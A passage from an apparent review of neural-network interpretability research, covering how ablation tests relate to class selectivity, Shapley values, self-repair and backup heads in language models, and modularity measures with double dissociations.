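| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of about 2.5 | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of about 20 | fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of 5 | fell by 0.5 points |
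| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of 10 | fell by about 1 point |

In ResNet18, even the smallest increase in selectivity that Leavitt and Morcos tried (α = 0.1) significantly lowered accuracy, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%.

A network might reduce the penalty by moving its selectivity into combinations of units. Suppose two units average 3 and 1 on cats, and 1 and 3 on dogs. Each has a selectivity of 0.5, but three times the first minus the second gives 8 on cats and 0 on dogs, a selectivity of 1. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity and found that these, too, became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about as selective as before. The networks may have moved some of their selectivity into combinations there instead of losing it. Canonical correlation analysis, which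 ignores rotations, also indicated that the penalised networks had learned different representations, not just rotated versions of the usual ones.

Training a network for or against a metric is a useful complement to ablation, but the two directions are not equally informative. If accuracy holds up after a large cut in selectivity, it evidently did not depend on that selectivity in individual units. A drop in accuracy when training for more selectivity is harder to interpret, because the cause could be the selectivity or a strong extra loss term competing with the task. Leavitt and Morcos ruled out some side effects, such as units that had stopped responding altogether, but could not rule out all of them, and they tested only image classifiers.

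### Selective units early in training

If networks can manage without selective units, it is puzzling that they learn so many. To find out why, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. ResNet-50 has four successive groups of layers. In the first three, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and fell again within a few more, while in the last group it stayed high.

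One experiment removed units from most to least selective at various points in training and compared the damage with that of random removal. In the first three groups of the fully trained network, removing the most selective units first did less damage than random removal. In the last group it did more, as one might expect so close to the output. Selective units in the first and third groups mattered more in the early epochs than later, but even then random removal did more damage.

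Ranadive and colleagues got a clearer result by penalising selectivity in the first three groups at α = −20, far beyond the strengths that had ruined accuracy for Leavitt and Morcos. Networks trained under this penalty throughout ended up significantly less accurate. If the penalty stopped after the first few epochs, they took more than 20 epochs to recover. Networks that trained normally for even one epoch before the penalty began did almost as well as networks with no penalty. Applying a mild penalty (α = −1) from the beginning made little difference, which fits the earlier finding that networks tolerate moderate cuts in selectivity.

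Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units provide a crude shortcut early in training, when the network is still close to linear and its early and late layers have similar representations, but they did not test this mechanism. Alternatively, such a strong penalty may disrupt the first epoch in ways that have little to do with selective units. In their experiments, both raising and lowering selectivity made the networks favour some classes in their answers for the first few epochs, and raising it did not improve learning.

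### Selectivity together with activity

The index may also predict so little because it ignores how strongly a unit responds, as the two invented goldfish units suggest. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) considered both selectivity and response strength in the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. They defined selectivity as the difference between a unit's average response to a class and its average response to others. By this definition, the goldfish unit with the stronger response is the more selective one, with a difference of 6. For each class, they divided a layer's units into four bands by selectivity and then split each band into four by average activity, which gave 16 groups of equal size.

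They set one group at a time to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of 1,000 classes. In all four networks, the correct class fell furthest when they removed the group that was both most selective and most active. The effect varied a great deal between classes. Removing this group from one layer of AlexNet lowered bookcases by nearly 300 places, whereas removing any one group from any layer lowered the junco, a small bird, by no more than 60.

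Probes picked out a different set of units. They could identify a class accurately both from units that responded strongly to it and from units that responded much more to everything else. Removing the second kind did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class, so those units contained information about the class that the network did not need.

Zeroing a very active unit is also a larger disturbance than zeroing a less active one, and Hayne and colleagues did not compare their ablations with other disturbances of the same size. High activity alone cannot explain the damage in AlexNet and VGG16, where few groups mattered much apart from the most selective and active one. It may explain more of the damage in MobileNetV2, where highly active groups were consistently important.

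Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removed larger groups of units. They studied a version of AlexNet that had learned without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image. Using pictures designed for brain-imaging experiments, they identified the units that responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They then silenced all the units selective for one category throughout the network and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's five best guesses included the right answer.

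When Prince and colleagues removed the face units, the ten most affected classes dropped by an average of 53.2 points. The same classes gained 2.4 points when they removed the scene units instead. They chose the ten classes using one set of images and measured the drop on another, which avoids exaggerating it. ImageNet has no class for faces, and the most affected classes included several dog breeds and seat belts, which often appear with people.

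Classes also lost more accuracy without a selective group if they normally activated it more strongly. The correlation between activity and the change in accuracy averaged −0.57, compared with close to zero for random groups with the same number of units in each layer. Prince and colleagues did not match these random groups for activity, but the difference suggests that it matters whether the units removed together have similar preferences. Removing one selective unit, as in the 2018 experiments, leaves other units with similar preferences in place.

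### What has held up

Later work has largely supported the finding that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it damages overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues quickly confirmed this, and the ResNet-50 results were consistent with it except in the layers nearest the output. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) found that removing such units could improve classification. There is less support for the stronger suggestion that selective units are harmful. Reducing selectivity improved accuracy in only one of the three networks that Leavitt and Morcos tested, and severely suppressing it throughout training made ResNet-50 less accurate.

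The result is also limited to selectivity for classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units selective for edge orientation reduced accuracy more than removing less selective units.

Newer work supports the idea that selective units matter for particular classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that silencing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected how an audio model classified musical genres, while silencing random neurons had no effect. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that disabling 28 neurons in a language model lowered performance by 17.8%. These neurons were chosen because they responded differently to a target task and to random inputs. Disabling neurons chosen by average impact or at random made almost no difference. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with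 Scale* (Dravid, Bahri et al., 2026) examines neurons that recur in separately trained models. These neurons become more selective as models grow, and removing them sharply reduces performance. But they were chosen because they recur, so the damage cannot be attributed to selectivity alone.

Measuring selectivity remains a problem. Gale and colleagues pointed out that researchers using different measures had drawn opposite conclusions about selective units, and judged that the class selectivity index gives misleadingly high values. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four measures of selectivity for faces in a VGG-16 network that recognised both faces and objects. The network was a favourable test case because earlier lesions had shown that it had feature maps specialised for faces. One measure, a face selectivity index, counted a unit as selective if it responded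 about twice as strongly to faces as to other things. The other three were statistical tests or measures of how well a unit's responses separate faces from other images.

The measures also gave different estimates of how common selectivity was. The index labelled up to 20% of individual units as face-selective, and the others at most 3%. For whole feature maps, one of the other measures labelled the most, up to 35%. Lado and Dobs compared each measure's scores with a lesion-based ranking of the feature maps in the last convolutional layer. The index's scores matched the ranking best, with a correlation of −0.29. The minus sign apparently indicates agreement, because rank 1 goes to the top feature map, but a correlation of this size accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranks.

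Selectivity for faces only weakly predicted the lesion ranking, even in a network with parts specialised for faces. This result comes from one network and one category, but it limits how much the choice of overall accuracy can explain. Lado and Dobs also trained classifiers to identify 100 people from the 96 feature maps that each measure selected. All four sets gave similar accuracy, so decoding could not show which measure best matched the lesion ranking.

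## What does it mean when removing a part changes little?

When an ablation changes little, the removed part may do little, another part may carry the same information, or later parts may compensate for the loss. A metric that gave the part a high score appears to fail the ablation test in all three cases, but it is clearly wrong only in the first.

### One answer from two units

Suppose a network scores 1 when it answers correctly and 0 when it does not, and its answer depends on two units, A and B. If either unit is enough for a correct answer, removing only one leaves the score at 1 because the other still supplies the answer, while removing both lowers it to 0. If the network needs both units, removing either one lowers the score to 0, and removing both has no further effect.

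Single ablations are misleading in both networks. The performance drops from removing each unit alone add up to 0 in the redundant network and 2 in the other, although removing both units together lowers performance by exactly 1 in each network. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither unit does anything in the redundant network, and that each unit is responsible for all of the performance in the other.

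*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found both arrangements in a language model's circuit for the task with Mary and John. Inputs that the model needed all at once almost always came from parts with different functions, while the parts involved were usually in nearby layers when one input was enough.

The same problem affects resample and counterfactual ablation, which many researchers call activation patching. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect includes an interaction term that depends on the state of other parts. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task, parts whose importance depended on other parts therefore seemed either unimportant or more important than they were.

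### Averaging over combinations

One remedy is to remove parts in many combinations and average the results. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s for sharing a group's earnings fairly among its members, does this as follows:

Shapley value of a part = average, over all orders of adding the parts, of (performance just after adding it − performance just before)

Two units can be added in two orders, and a unit's value is the average of what it adds in each. In the redundant network, A raises performance from 0 to 1 if it is added first and adds nothing if it is added second. The reverse is true in the network that needs both units, so A's value is ½ in both networks.

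| | Either unit is enough | Both units are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing one unit | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of removing both units | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each unit | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction between the units | −1 | +1 |

These values correct the mistakes of single ablation. A part gets zero if it makes no difference in any combination of parts, but both units in the redundant network get nonzero values. The values add up to the whole network's performance if the network scores zero with every part removed.

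But the Shapley values are the same in both networks, although one network survives the loss of a unit and the other does not. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) explains that fully describing one part's effect in a network of k parts requires 2^(k−1) measurements, one for each combination of the other parts, and that the Shapley value is only the mean of these. For unit A, the two measurements are 0 and 1 in both networks, but A matters only when B is absent in the redundant network and only when B is present in the other. The interaction in the table captures this difference. It is the value of the pair minus the value of each unit alone, which is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in the redundant network and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 in the other.

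Researchers cannot try every combination of parts in a large network, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone have about 2 × 10^43 combinations. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) therefore estimated the values of an image network's filters by sampling, with an algorithm that uses earlier results to choose what to measure next. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the method to networks with many outputs. In a network that generates faces, for example, each unit's value is an array the size of the image.

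### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single ablations with Shapley values in a network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network, whose connections had been shaped by simulated evolution, scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Fakhar and Hilgetag silenced every neuron and cut every connection in turn, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings of the network's parts. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so the network could not relearn.

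Removing neuron 0 barely affected the score, but cutting only its connection to itself, one of its eleven connections, did more damage than any other single ablation. Neuron 0 stands for the action of doing nothing. An input neuron excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that connection, the network often selects neuron 0 over the other actions, and the player freezes. If the exciting input is also cut, neuron 0 stays quiet and the score recovers. Neuroscientists call it the Sprague effect when a second lesion undoes the harm of a first.

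By Shapley value, neuron 0 was the most important neuron, and its connection to itself accounted for most of that importance. The exciting input had a large negative value because it did harm in every combination that lacked the self-connection. Single ablation did not reveal this harm, because cutting that input alone made almost no difference.

The Shapley ranking is not necessarily more correct than the other one. In a random order, half of the other parts come before a given part on average, so a typical comparison involves a network with about half of its parts missing. Such a network may be off-distribution, and its behaviour may reveal little about normal play. Removing only neuron 0 from the intact network does have little effect. Fakhar and Hilgetag also point out that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes.

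Whether a metric passes can depend on whether it is tested against single ablations or Shapley values. Fakhar and Hilgetag measured how much each single ablation changed the correlations between neurons' activities. Larger changes were associated with lower scores after the same ablation, but had no relationship with the Shapley values.

### Self-repair

In the redundant two-unit network, B does the same thing whether or not A is present. In a language model, though, ablating one part can change what other parts do. Researchers call this self-repair when the change offsets some of the damage, and they detect it by comparing the ablated part's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the part's own output adds to the logit of an answer while everything else stays the same. The total effect is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the part and let everything after it respond.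 Ablation should also disrupt later parts that use the missing output, so one might expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that, for most layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, later layers partly compensated when a layer was removed. The study used resample ablation on one layer at a time, with 1,209 prompts that each called for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. These responses were strongest when a middle layer was ablated, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the ablated layer's direct effect explained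 92% of the variance in the later layers' response.

An earlier explanation for why removing a part changes little was dropout, a training method that disables random parts so that a network learns to cope without them. But the language model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout. They warned that the most important parts may also be the most robust to ablation, and cited the selectivity experiments of Morcos and colleagues as a case where researchers should have examined later parts too. However, their evidence comes from that one language model, and the selectivity experiments used image classifiers.

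Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They calculated

self-repair = change in the correct word's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

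Rescaling can offset part of the loss from removing a head, even if no other part takes over its role. Just before computing the logits, a language model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Suppose that the correct word's logit is 15 and a head supplies 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes the divisor 2% smaller, the remaining 14.5 grows to about 14.8, so the logit falls by only about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that this rescaling could make up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. For one head they examined, zero ablation reduced the divisor on every word tested, while resample ablation did so on 91% of them.

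Removing a head can also change little because later neurons were partly cancelling its output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward block often offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect. The neurons that did this varied between prompts, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had one clear explanation.

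### Backups that wait for a failure

The most familiar case of self-repair is in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, where three heads called name movers help produce the right name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the wrong one. Removing all three name movers lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the combined contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

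To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues ablated each remaining head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them:

backup score = size of the head's effect without the name movers − size of its effect with them

A known backup scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined heads one by one in the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not expose the backups, so they were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular and not to damage in general. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal activity, the margin fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups were making up for the loss.

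They also proved that some backups cannot be found by examining parts one at a time. They constructed a network in which a backup and a useless part have the same activity and the same effect on the output when slightly altered, and neither changes the output when ablated alone. No score calculated from these quantities can separate the two, including class selectivity and any other metric that uses only a part's own activity in the intact network. The proof doesn't cover metrics of joint activity, and a score based on which heads were active together found GPT-2 small's backups nearly as well as the two-stage ablation did.

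### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some parts oppose others all the time, and that removing a part merely releases the opposition to it rather than activating backups.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) that had to judge whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, and each model judged between 478 and 598 such pairs correctly. They measured behaviour by the margin between the logits for the right and wrong verdicts. In each model, much of this margin depended on one or two neurons, which they call the core. Replacing these neurons' activity with their activity on the partner statement reduced the margin by 53% to 57%.

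Instead of only removing the core's signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied it continuously. If a core neuron's activity is a on the current statement and m is the midpoint between a and its activity on the partner, they set it to

m + λ(a − m)

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 nothing changes, at λ = 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it behaves as it would for the partner statement.

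Any ordinary ablation that sets the activity to a value v is then a dose of (v − m)/(a − m). Suppose the neuron's activity is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so that m = 4. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which doubles the signal without reversing it. Mean ablation is less extreme on average, but its dose can still be large when the neuron's activity differs little within a pair, and it reached a magnitude of 5.1 in the models tested. Resample ablation gives a dose near 1 if the other input has the same answer and near −1 if it has the opposite one.

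At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much certain later neurons, and other directions in the models' weights, contributed to the margin. They did this by giving a direction the activity it had on the partner statement, with the core dosed by the same rule, and recording how far the margin fell. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contribution approximately followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

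Here "own" is what the direction contributes independently of the core's signal, and the slope γ measures how strongly the direction responds to that signal. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it pushes against the core, and one with a positive slope is a relay.

One counterweight neuron in Mistral-7B has an "own" value of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. It normally contributes −0.79, which works against the correct verdict. Its contribution is −0.39 at λ = 0 and about +0.01 at λ = −1. On the fitted line, it responds to the core at the same rate throughout, but someone who compared only the intact and ablated models would see its contribution rise and might conclude that it had started compensating for the ablation.

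Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The typical prediction was off by 9% of a direction's range, and the lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. The slopes were also partly predictable without running the model. They tended to be steeper where the core's output weights were more closely aligned with the direction's input weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This alignment did not predict whether a direction was a counterweight or a relay.

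Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on parts they had not chosen themselves, using GPT-2 small's name-moving circuit. They varied the signal of two name movers and measured ten later heads that other researchers had identified. Seven followed the law, including five of the known backups, and all seven were counterweights. The head with by far the steepest slope was already known to suppress whichever word the model is about to predict. Of the other three heads, two hardly responded, and one had a curved response that became linear once they also controlled the suppressing head.

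### Release or recruitment?

The backups in GPT-2 small fit the release account fairly well. They were already contributing 0.57 before Gong and colleagues removed anything, so they were not dormant in the proof's strict sense. A head can support the right answer and still have a negative slope if its own contribution is positive and the core's signal reduces it. Its support then grows as the signal weakens. Likewise, when Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, the backups' response grew.

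The evidence for a general law is narrower because, apart from the GPT-2 check, it comes from one true-or-false task, with the verdict read at a single word. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose output promoted or suppressed words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays describes that selection, not language models as a whole. The selection would have missed any backup whose output did not promote or suppress such words.

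The straight line is also only an approximation, and a slightly curved line predicted the held-out doses with about a sixth of its squared error. Those doses lie between the fitted ones, so predicting them shows that the response is smooth. Beyond λ = −1, most responses level off. Many ordinary ablations fall outside the tested range, including mean ablation of one GPT-2 name mover on 40% of the prompt pairs. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out parts that contribute almost nothing in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

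### When a metric seems to fail

When a metric gives a part a high score but removing the part changes little, other parts may have been opposing it all along, or they may compensate only once it is removed. These two explanations call for different checks. If other parts were already opposing it, the ablation also removes the effect of their opposition, so the measured change is the part's own contribution minus that opposition. The part may be highly active and influential in the intact network, so the metric may describe the network correctly but predict the effect of removal poorly. Holding later parts at their normal activity during the ablation keeps the opposition in place and reveals the part's direct effect. Varying the strength of the ablation shows whether the opposition was already there.

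Counterweights can also distort the correlation between a metric and ablation damage, because removing one tends to improve the answer. A metric that correctly gives counterweights high scores would then look less valid than it is. The researcher should also compare the scores with the size of the change each removal causes, regardless of its direction.

If the network has dormant backups, the researcher has to remove parts together. A low score for such a backup is correct if the metric is meant only to describe how the intact network works, but wrong if it is meant to predict how the network will respond to damage. Tests of class selectivity may have been affected by a simpler kind of redundancy, because they removed single units and left others with similar preferences in place.

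Claims of redundancy need their own evidence. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits that four models used to distinguish living from non-living things, removed them and used the same method to search for replacements. It found almost none, although it could not rule out a backup spread across a much larger set of connections. Someone who defends a metric by appealing to backups should be able to name the parts involved and show that removing them together does more damage than removing matched controls. If removing them together also changes little, it is more likely that the metric gave high scores to parts the network does not need for that task.

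## Do measures of modularity find parts with separate functions?

A researcher who wants to remove parts together must first decide how to group them. One option is to group units that are densely connected to one another, since they may form a module that does one job. Measures of structural modularity describe only how units are connected, so researchers have used lesions to test whether the units in a group also share a function.

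### Dividing a network into groups

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, treat an image classifier as a graph whose nodes are units or feature maps. In one version, the strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight between two units, which links only adjacent layers and requires no data. In the other, it is the squared rank correlation between two units' activity over a set of images, which can link units anywhere in the network. Both versions ignore signs, so a unit that inhibits another counts as linked to it as strongly as one that excites it.

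The aim is to divide the nodes into groups with strong edges inside them and weak edges between them. Hod and colleagues do this by minimising the normalised cut:

n-cut = ½ × sum over groups of (strength of edges leaving the group / total edge strength of the group's units)

A unit's total edge strength is the sum of the strengths of all its edges, so an edge inside a group counts twice in the group's total. Suppose units A, B, C and D form a chain whose edges have strengths 4, 1 and 4. Cutting the chain in the middle removes an edge of strength 1, and the units on each side have a total strength of 4 + 5 = 9, so the n-cut is ½ × (1/9 + 1/9) = 0.11. Separating A from the rest gives ½ × (4/4 + 4/14) = 0.64, which is much worse. Without the division by total strength, minimising the cut would often split off a single weakly connected unit.

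Finding the best division of a large graph takes too long, so Hod and colleagues use spectral clustering, which solves an easier approximation. It uses the graph's eigenvectors to give each unit coordinates that place strongly linked units close together, then groups nearby units. The researcher chooses the number of groups, here 16 for small networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet. The algorithm returns that many groups even if the network has no real modules, so the groups need an independent test.

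### Lesioning the groups

Hod and colleagues split each group by layer and disabled one piece at a time by setting all its incoming and outgoing weights to zero. They compared the damage with that from disabling each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Importance was the drop in overall accuracy. Coherence, in these lesion tests, was the largest drop in accuracy for any class minus the smallest. If a lesion lowers accuracy by 30 points on cats, 2 points on trucks and something in between on every other class, its coherence is 28.

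To compare groups with their controls, they calculated

effect measure = average over groups of 2x / (x + μ)

where x is a group's importance or coherence and μ is the average for its random groups. A single group scores 1 if it matches its controls, 1.2 if its result is one and a half times theirs, and 0.8 if it is two-thirds of theirs. The ranges below cover two ways of clustering, one using the whole network at once and the other taking each layer separately.

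| Network and images | Importance, groups from weights | Importance, groups from activity | Coherence, groups from weights | Coherence, groups from activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.06–1.12 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.65–0.69 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0.81–0.84 | 0.94–1.08 | 0.53–0.64 | 0.54–0.63 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68–0.81 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.41–0.69 | 0.68–0.70 |
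| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.17–1.21 | 1.06–1.13 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.86–0.88 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93–0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 |

Only in VGG-16 were the groups more important than random ones by every method of clustering. Coherence was below 1 in every network.

A value below 1 does not always mean that the groups did worse than random ones, because high results raise the value less than low results reduce it. Suppose half the groups score 0 and half score 2, and the same is true of random groups. Both kinds average 1, but the effect measure averages only (0 + 4/3)/2 = 0.67.

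Hod and colleagues also used a test that avoids this problem. They ranked each group against its own 19 controls and checked whether high ranks were more common than expected by chance. High ranks for importance were more common than chance in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and clustering method. Clustering therefore finds some unusually important groups, even where the typical group is no more important than a random one. High ranks for coherence were more common than chance in only 2 of the 20 combinations, both in the CIFAR-10 network with groups formed from weights. In VGG-16, the groups tended to rank below their controls for coherence, which means that damaging them tended to affect classes more evenly than damaging random groups did.

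Importance is weak evidence of a separate function, since a group that every class needs is important without being specialised. Coherence is closer to functional specialisation, but the groups mostly failed the test for it. Hod and colleagues suggest that the groups have distinct subtasks that do not correspond to classes. To test this, they generated images to activate a whole group, and found that these usually activated the clustered groups more than images generated the same way activated random groups. The effect measure reached 1.38 for groups formed from activity, but those groups had an advantage because the clustering had selected units whose activity was correlated. For groups formed from weights, it never exceeded 1.10.

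They also trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of two narrow digits shown side by side in an image. Almost all the groups in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, more so than random groups. But the first layer, unlike deeper layers, connects directly to the pixels, so its wiring largely determines which half a unit can respond to.

Clustering might also just collect units that duplicate one another. Hod and colleagues checked this with CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or a penalty on large weights, because both encourage redundancy. The effect measure for importance rose to 0.99–1.05 and the one for coherence to 1.00–1.08. Redundancy therefore does not seem to have created the apparent specialisation, and may have hidden some of it by letting other units compensate for lesioned ones.

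### Modules that do not specialise

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built modules into a network and measured whether they took on separate functions. Their main network had two modules of 25 units, each receiving an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. An efficient solution is for each module to recognise its digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

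Every possible connection within a module was present, but only a fraction p of those between modules. Béna and Goodman measured structural modularity with a standard score called Q, the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share expected if connections were placed at random. Here the first share is 1/(1 + p) and the second is ½, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − ½ = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and approaches 0.5 as the connections between them disappear.

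They measured functional specialisation in three ways:

- **Probing:** They trained a new classifier to identify each digit from one module's activity.
- **Ablation:** They trained a new classifier to identify the digits from both modules, then masked one module and recorded how much accuracy fell for each digit.
- **Correlation:** They tested how similar a module's activity remained when one digit stayed the same and the other changed.

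Each measure gives a module a score for each digit, rescaled so that 0 means no link with that digit and 1 a perfect one. The module's specialisation is the difference between its two scores, and the network's is

specialisation = |difference for module 1 − difference for module 2| / 2

If probes identify a module's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 28% of the time, the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.2, because guessing is right 10% of the time. The difference for that module is 0.7. If the other module mirrors it, with a difference of −0.7, the network scores 0.7. Even the efficient solution would score only about 0.89 on probing, because knowing whether the other digit is odd or even raises the chance of guessing it from 10% to 20%.

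All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, a level usually considered very modular, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. This is partly because Q barely changes over the range where the amount of information the modules can exchange becomes severely limited. At Q = 0.4, p is about 0.11, which leaves roughly 69 connections in each direction for a task that requires sending one bit. Q is 0.484 with ten connections in each direction and 0.498 with one.

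The agreement among the three measures supports them, but none tests how well the network performs its original task without a module. Even the ablation measure depends on a newly trained classifier, so a module could look unspecialised because it holds information about the other digit that the network never uses.

Béna and Goodman also varied the task and the architecture. Modules specialised more when they had few units or few connections between them, and less when each received both digits or when the two digits tended to be the same. When each module produced its own answer and the network used the more confident one, one module often came to make all the decisions while the other supplied context. The three measures score this division of labour as low specialisation. When modules had many connections between them, specialisation fell as soon as they began to communicate, so the scores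 can depend on when a researcher measures it.

Béna and Goodman used small networks with one kind of task, and did not compare Q with other measures of structural modularity. Their results refute the idea that structural modularity guarantees specialisation, but do not show how often one occurs without the other in large trained networks. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear modules, also finds that specialisation is difficult to achieve and needs particular conditions.

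### Opposite effects from two lesions

A lesion that harms one ability more than another does not show that the damaged part is specialised, because the harmed ability may be more fragile. The coherence measure of Hod and colleagues has this weakness, since a fragile class would lose the most accuracy whichever group they removed. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion harms the first ability and spares the second, while another lesion does the reverse.

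Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives the example of two people who had reading problems after brain damage. One, KT, could read every regular word and every invented word, but only 47% of words with irregular spellings. The other, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Both patterns can't be explained by one kind of reading being easier to damage than the other, so many researchers inferred that the brain has one module for applying spelling rules and another for recognising whole words.

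Some apparent double dissociations come from different amounts of damage to a single resource. Suppose mild damage leaves performance at 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, while severe damage leaves it at 20% and 40%. The mildly damaged patient does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the severely damaged patient does the reverse, but the mildly damaged patient outperforms the other on both tasks. Bullinaria warns against inferring modules from this pattern. A stronger double dissociation requires each patient to outperform the other on one of the tasks, as KT and WB do.

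### Double dissociation without modules

Plaut's 1995 paper *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* produced the stronger kind of dissociation in a network with no separate modules for the two abilities. The dissociation was modelled on two patients with opposite difficulties in reading concrete words, such as "milk", and abstract words, such as "evidence". PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, while CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words. Plaut and Shallice, who had developed the network two years earlier, called CAV the only known patient with this type of reading disorder who did not read concrete words better than abstract ones.

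The network converted a word's letters into its meaning, and its meaning into its sound. It learned 20 pairs of words that differed by one letter, such as "rope" and "role". Each meaning was a pattern over 98 features, and concrete words had more features than abstract ones. Plaut and Shallice justified this with evidence that people find it easier to say things about what a concrete word refers to than about what an abstract word refers to.

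The letters first activated a rough version of the meaning through a layer of hidden units. A loop of "clean-up" units then adjusted this pattern until it settled on a meaning the network had learned. Concrete and abstract words both used both routes, but to different degrees. As McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, the many features of concrete words helped them make better use of the loop, so they depended less on the direct connections from the letters. Removing some of those direct connections mainly harmed abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete ones.

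The network therefore had no module for abstract words and none for concrete words, but the two lesion sites contributed differently. Bullinaria argues that the disagreement is largely about whether to call such sites "modules". He holds that damage not confined to such a site produces dissociations in only one direction, provided that each unit in the network makes only a small contribution and the items differ in just one respect. Regular items then survive damage better than irregular ones, and frequent items better than rare ones. But if the irregular items are also the more frequent ones, the two effects oppose each other, and damage spread across the whole network can produce even a strong double dissociation without modules.

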